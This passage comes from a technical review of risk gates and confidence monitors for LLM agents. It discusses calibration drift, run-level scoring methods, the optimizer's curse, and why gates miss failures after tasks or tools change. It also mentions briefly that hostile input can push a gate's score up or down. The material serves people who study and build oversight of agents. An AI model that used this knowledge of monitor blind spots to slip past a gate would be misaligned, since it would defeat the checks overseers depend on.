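All four models were overconfident late in the task, although the figure for Gemini comes from only 13 late steps. The step number predicted outcomes well on the chores because successful runs finish early, so a run that reaches step 40 is more likely to fail. Its AUROC there was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the models' stated probabilities. Llama's 0.293 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so a gate that used Llama's estimates would have done worse than one that ignored them.

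An average over all steps hides the late overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap rose steadily from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth, but the ECE over all steps was only 0.125. Isotonic regression on the pooled steps lowered the ECE to 0.028 but barely changed the late gaps. A developer has to check early and late steps separately and should report whether each gap is positive or negative. This takes a lot of data because fewer runs reach the late steps.

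By then it may also be too late to act. In the chores, the first wrong step came about 35 percent of the way through a run for Qwen and 20 percent for Llama. Both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that step, so a gate that relied on step confidence would have let most of these first mistakes through. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake. But only 10 percent of Qwen's and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used to undo the damage.

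### One score for a whole run

*ToolChain-CRC* and *TRACER* turn the scores of single steps into one score for a run, but with different aims. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, want to limit how often an agent delivers a result after something went wrong along the way, such as a search that returned the wrong document. They combine the step scores sⱼ with a formula that engineers call noisy-or:

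run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

If the scores are true failure probabilities and the steps are independent, the run score is the chance of at least one failure. Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.40, the same as one step at 0.40 and nine at zero.

The method's guarantee still holds if the steps within a run depend on each other in any way, because the method applies conformal risk control to complete runs. The guarantee only requires the past runs and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

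Opoku and Banahene ran 20 repetitions of a simulation in which searches and tools became less reliable. They aimed for at most 8 percent of all runs to be both faulty and accepted. After the change, the rate was 11.0 percent with a gate that scored only the final answer. Scoring the whole run lowered it to 2.4 percent, and also adapting to the change lowered it to 1.9 percent, so most of the improvement came from scoring the earlier steps.

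Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the idea that a few bad moments decide whether an agent fails. They measure four warning signs: improbable wording, repetition of earlier messages, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting. The score for the run is then:

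run score = (1 − w) × (average of the riskiest steps) + w × (riskiest step)

Suppose a run has 50 steps. Its five riskiest steps score 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and all the others score 0.1. The five average 0.4, so with w = 0.5 the run scores 0.65. A second run with a score of 0.2 at every step scores 0.2 overall. A plain average would rank the second run as riskier, at 0.20 compared with 0.13 for the first.

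This score is not a probability. Tayebati and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of failure. The bound assumes that each step's failure probability is at most some constant times its risk score, and that the risks of all but the worst steps add up to a small amount. Nobody knows the constant in advance. The bound amounts to the constant times the sum of all the step risks, so it gives no particular reason to focus on the worst steps.

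The case for *TRACER* is mainly empirical. Tayebati and colleagues tested it with three models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Its AUROC for predicting failed tasks was between 0.67 and 0.81, and it beat the best of four other measures, which scored between 0.53 and 0.69, in all nine combinations of model and company. Taking the largest warning sign at each step also beat adding them up in all nine, but in eight the difference was 0.03 or less. With only 50 to 115 tasks per company, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

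With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 68 to 97 percent of failed tasks. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what share of successful tasks also crossed the threshold, because a score that flagged every task immediately would catch 100 percent of failures.

When a gate checks every step, false alarms accumulate over the run, just as they do across separate gates. To limit false alarms per task, a developer should set the threshold from the highest score in each past run, not from the scores of single steps.

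### Picking the safest-looking action

Many agents consider several possible actions and choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a true failure probability of 5 percent, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen action's estimate averages about 1.9 percent, although its true risk is still 5 percent. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

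The error compounds over a task. If the agent makes 20 such choices and failures are independent, its estimates imply a 32 percent chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 64 percent.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimate is still sensible when the true risks differ. Suppose they vary around 5 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The lowest of ten estimates then averages 2.8 percent, while the true risk of that action averages 3.9 percent, so the choice lowers the risk by only half as much as estimated. The designer can correct this by moving every estimate halfway toward the overall average, or by calibrating on the actions the agent actually chose, because their failure rate already includes the effect of choosing.

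The curse also gives a reason to use ensemble disagreement that someone who favors a single probability could accept. If ten candidate actions all have a true risk of 5 percent, but the estimates for five have errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the estimates for the other five have errors of 3 points, the lowest estimate will usually be one of those with larger errors. An agent that searches for the safest-looking action therefore tends to find actions whose risk it has estimated badly. Moving the noisier estimates further toward the average makes the comparison fair. Ensemble disagreement can help identify those estimates if it tracks the size of the errors.

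### Actions that the gate never lets through

When a gate holds an action, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so retraining on the log can correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates. If the gate assigns a failure probability of 0.02 to changes that fail 30 percent of the time, it executes them, the failures appear in the log, and the next round of training corrects the estimate. But it holds every change in a group that fails 2 percent of the time if it assigns them a probability of 0.30, and the log then contains no outcomes that could reveal the mistake.

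Even a log from a process without a gate can contain little evidence about rare cases. In the purchasing records that Pal and Bhattacharya analyzed, 1.65 percent of decisions involved a combination of situation and action with fewer than 50 examples, and 12.5 percent involved one with fewer than 1,000. They cite earlier research showing that logged data cannot be used to determine the value of actions that the logged process hardly ever took. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that if an uncertainty score controls when the agent stops during a test of that score, it also determines which cases the test includes, so the researcher has to switch that control off or correct for its effect.

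The usual remedy is to execute a small random share of the actions that the gate would hold. Suppose the gate would hold 1,000 booking changes with an average estimated failure probability of 0.40, and the firm executes 50 of them, chosen at random. With the earlier losses of 10 for a failed change and 2 for a held one, each of the 50 has an expected loss of 4 instead of 2 if the estimate is right, so the audit adds 100 to the firm's expected loss.

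If the gate is too cautious and only 10 percent of these changes would fail, the audit saves about 50. The firm would expect five failures among the 50 audited changes, just few enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below the 20 percent threshold. Executing such changes in the future would save about 1 per change.

The selection must be random, because staff who choose which held actions to try tend to pick the ones that look harmless. Each of the 50 audited changes then represents 20 held ones, so the developer gives it a weight of 20 when retraining the predictor. These large weights make the estimates noisy. If the true failure rate is 40 percent, the estimate from 50 audits has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

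A firm should not audit its gate by running held commands on the live system if they could have severe or irreversible consequences, such as deleting a bookings table. It can instead run the command on an isolated copy of the system, or ask a person whether the command would have been right. Both are less reliable than a real outcome, since the copy may lack the other program that causes the collisions and the reviewer may not know the date format either.

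### After a change of model, tools or tasks

Old data can remain a good guide if the process stays the same. Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80 percent of the purchases and tested it on the rest. Its expected accuracy at each step was, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of its actual accuracy.

Thresholds are less dependable when the tasks change. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score an agent's proposed actions given everything the agent had done so far. They set its thresholds from the highest score in each safe run of one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used them unchanged on three others.

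| Benchmark | Safe runs interrupted | Unsafe runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| AgentDojo | 29.4% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 9.8% | 77.2% |

The 3.7 percent figure is consistent with one false alarm in 27 safe runs, so the true rate on SafetyDrift could be as high as 19 percent. Only the rise on AgentDojo is clearly too large to be due to chance. The share of unsafe runs the gate caught fell by about 20 percentage points on all three. This was a demanding test because SafetyDrift contains risks that build up slowly, while the other benchmarks mostly contain immediate ones. The researchers suggest that recalibrating on a little data from the new setting might help, but they don't report trying it.

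Disagreement between ensemble members may not reveal such a change. Suppose the rental firm's software supplier switches the date field from day first to month first. All ten members learned from older records, so they all still give the agent's action a failure probability of 0.02. The variance is zero and the agent is confident, but many of the dates will now be wrong. No way of merging the three signals can fix this, because none of them has changed. An attacker can also use hostile input to raise or lower the score.

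The outcomes do change, so the firm should monitor those. Opoku and Banahene describe an alarm that can run continuously without accumulating false alarms. In a simple version for a tolerated failure rate of 5 percent, the firm starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 2.9 after each failure and by 0.9 after each success, and sounds the alarm if it reaches 20. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the average multiplier is

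0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

so the number has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the failure rate is 20 percent from the start, the alarm sounds after fewer than 30 actions on average. A long period with few failures brings the number close to zero, which delays a later alarm, so the firm should restart the count regularly and accept a new 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. The alarm also can't be faster than the firm's discovery of its failures, and a wrong return date may go unnoticed until the customer turns up.

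Once the firm has new outcomes, it can refit the score. If the change has multiplied the odds of failure by the same factor for every action, only the constant b in Platt scaling needs to change. About 50 failures are enough to estimate that factor to within roughly 30 percent, which takes 2,500 executed actions if 2 percent of them fail.

Refitting restores calibration more easily than it restores ranking. In the question-answering experiment by Lin and colleagues, refitting on 25 labeled runs gave better calibration than the raw stated confidence in about three-quarters of random data splits, and refitting on 200 runs almost always did. More labels did not improve the AUROC. For Llama on the chores, recalibration reduced the ECE to less than 0.001 by giving almost every step the same chance of success, which is useless for choosing which steps to hold. If a new tool fails in ways that the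 old signals don't reflect, the developer needs new signals.

Until enough new outcomes arrive, the firm can give more weight to the old runs that most resemble the current ones. ToolChain-CRC does this, and it makes the gate stricter when few old runs are similar. Opoku and Banahene tested it with an agent that searched public text and used a scripted counting tool. After they made the searches and tasks harder, 22.9 percent of all runs were faulty but passed a threshold fixed beforehand, well above the 8 percent limit. The adaptive version lowered this to 5.5 percent.

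The gate stayed within the limit by holding 86.4 percent of the runs. Of every 1,000 runs, it accepted 136, and 55 of those were faulty, so about 40 percent of the accepted runs still failed. The limit allows this because a held run counts as no loss. More than 90 percent of the agent's searches were failing by then, so holding nearly everything was probably right.

The theorem behind the adaptive version allows the risk to exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the distance between old and new runs. In a separate stress test, Opoku and Banahene estimated this allowance, plus a margin for sampling error, at 67.5 percentage points for a typical run after the change. That is more than eight times the limit, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing in this case. They present the number as a warning that the old data no longer fit the new runs.
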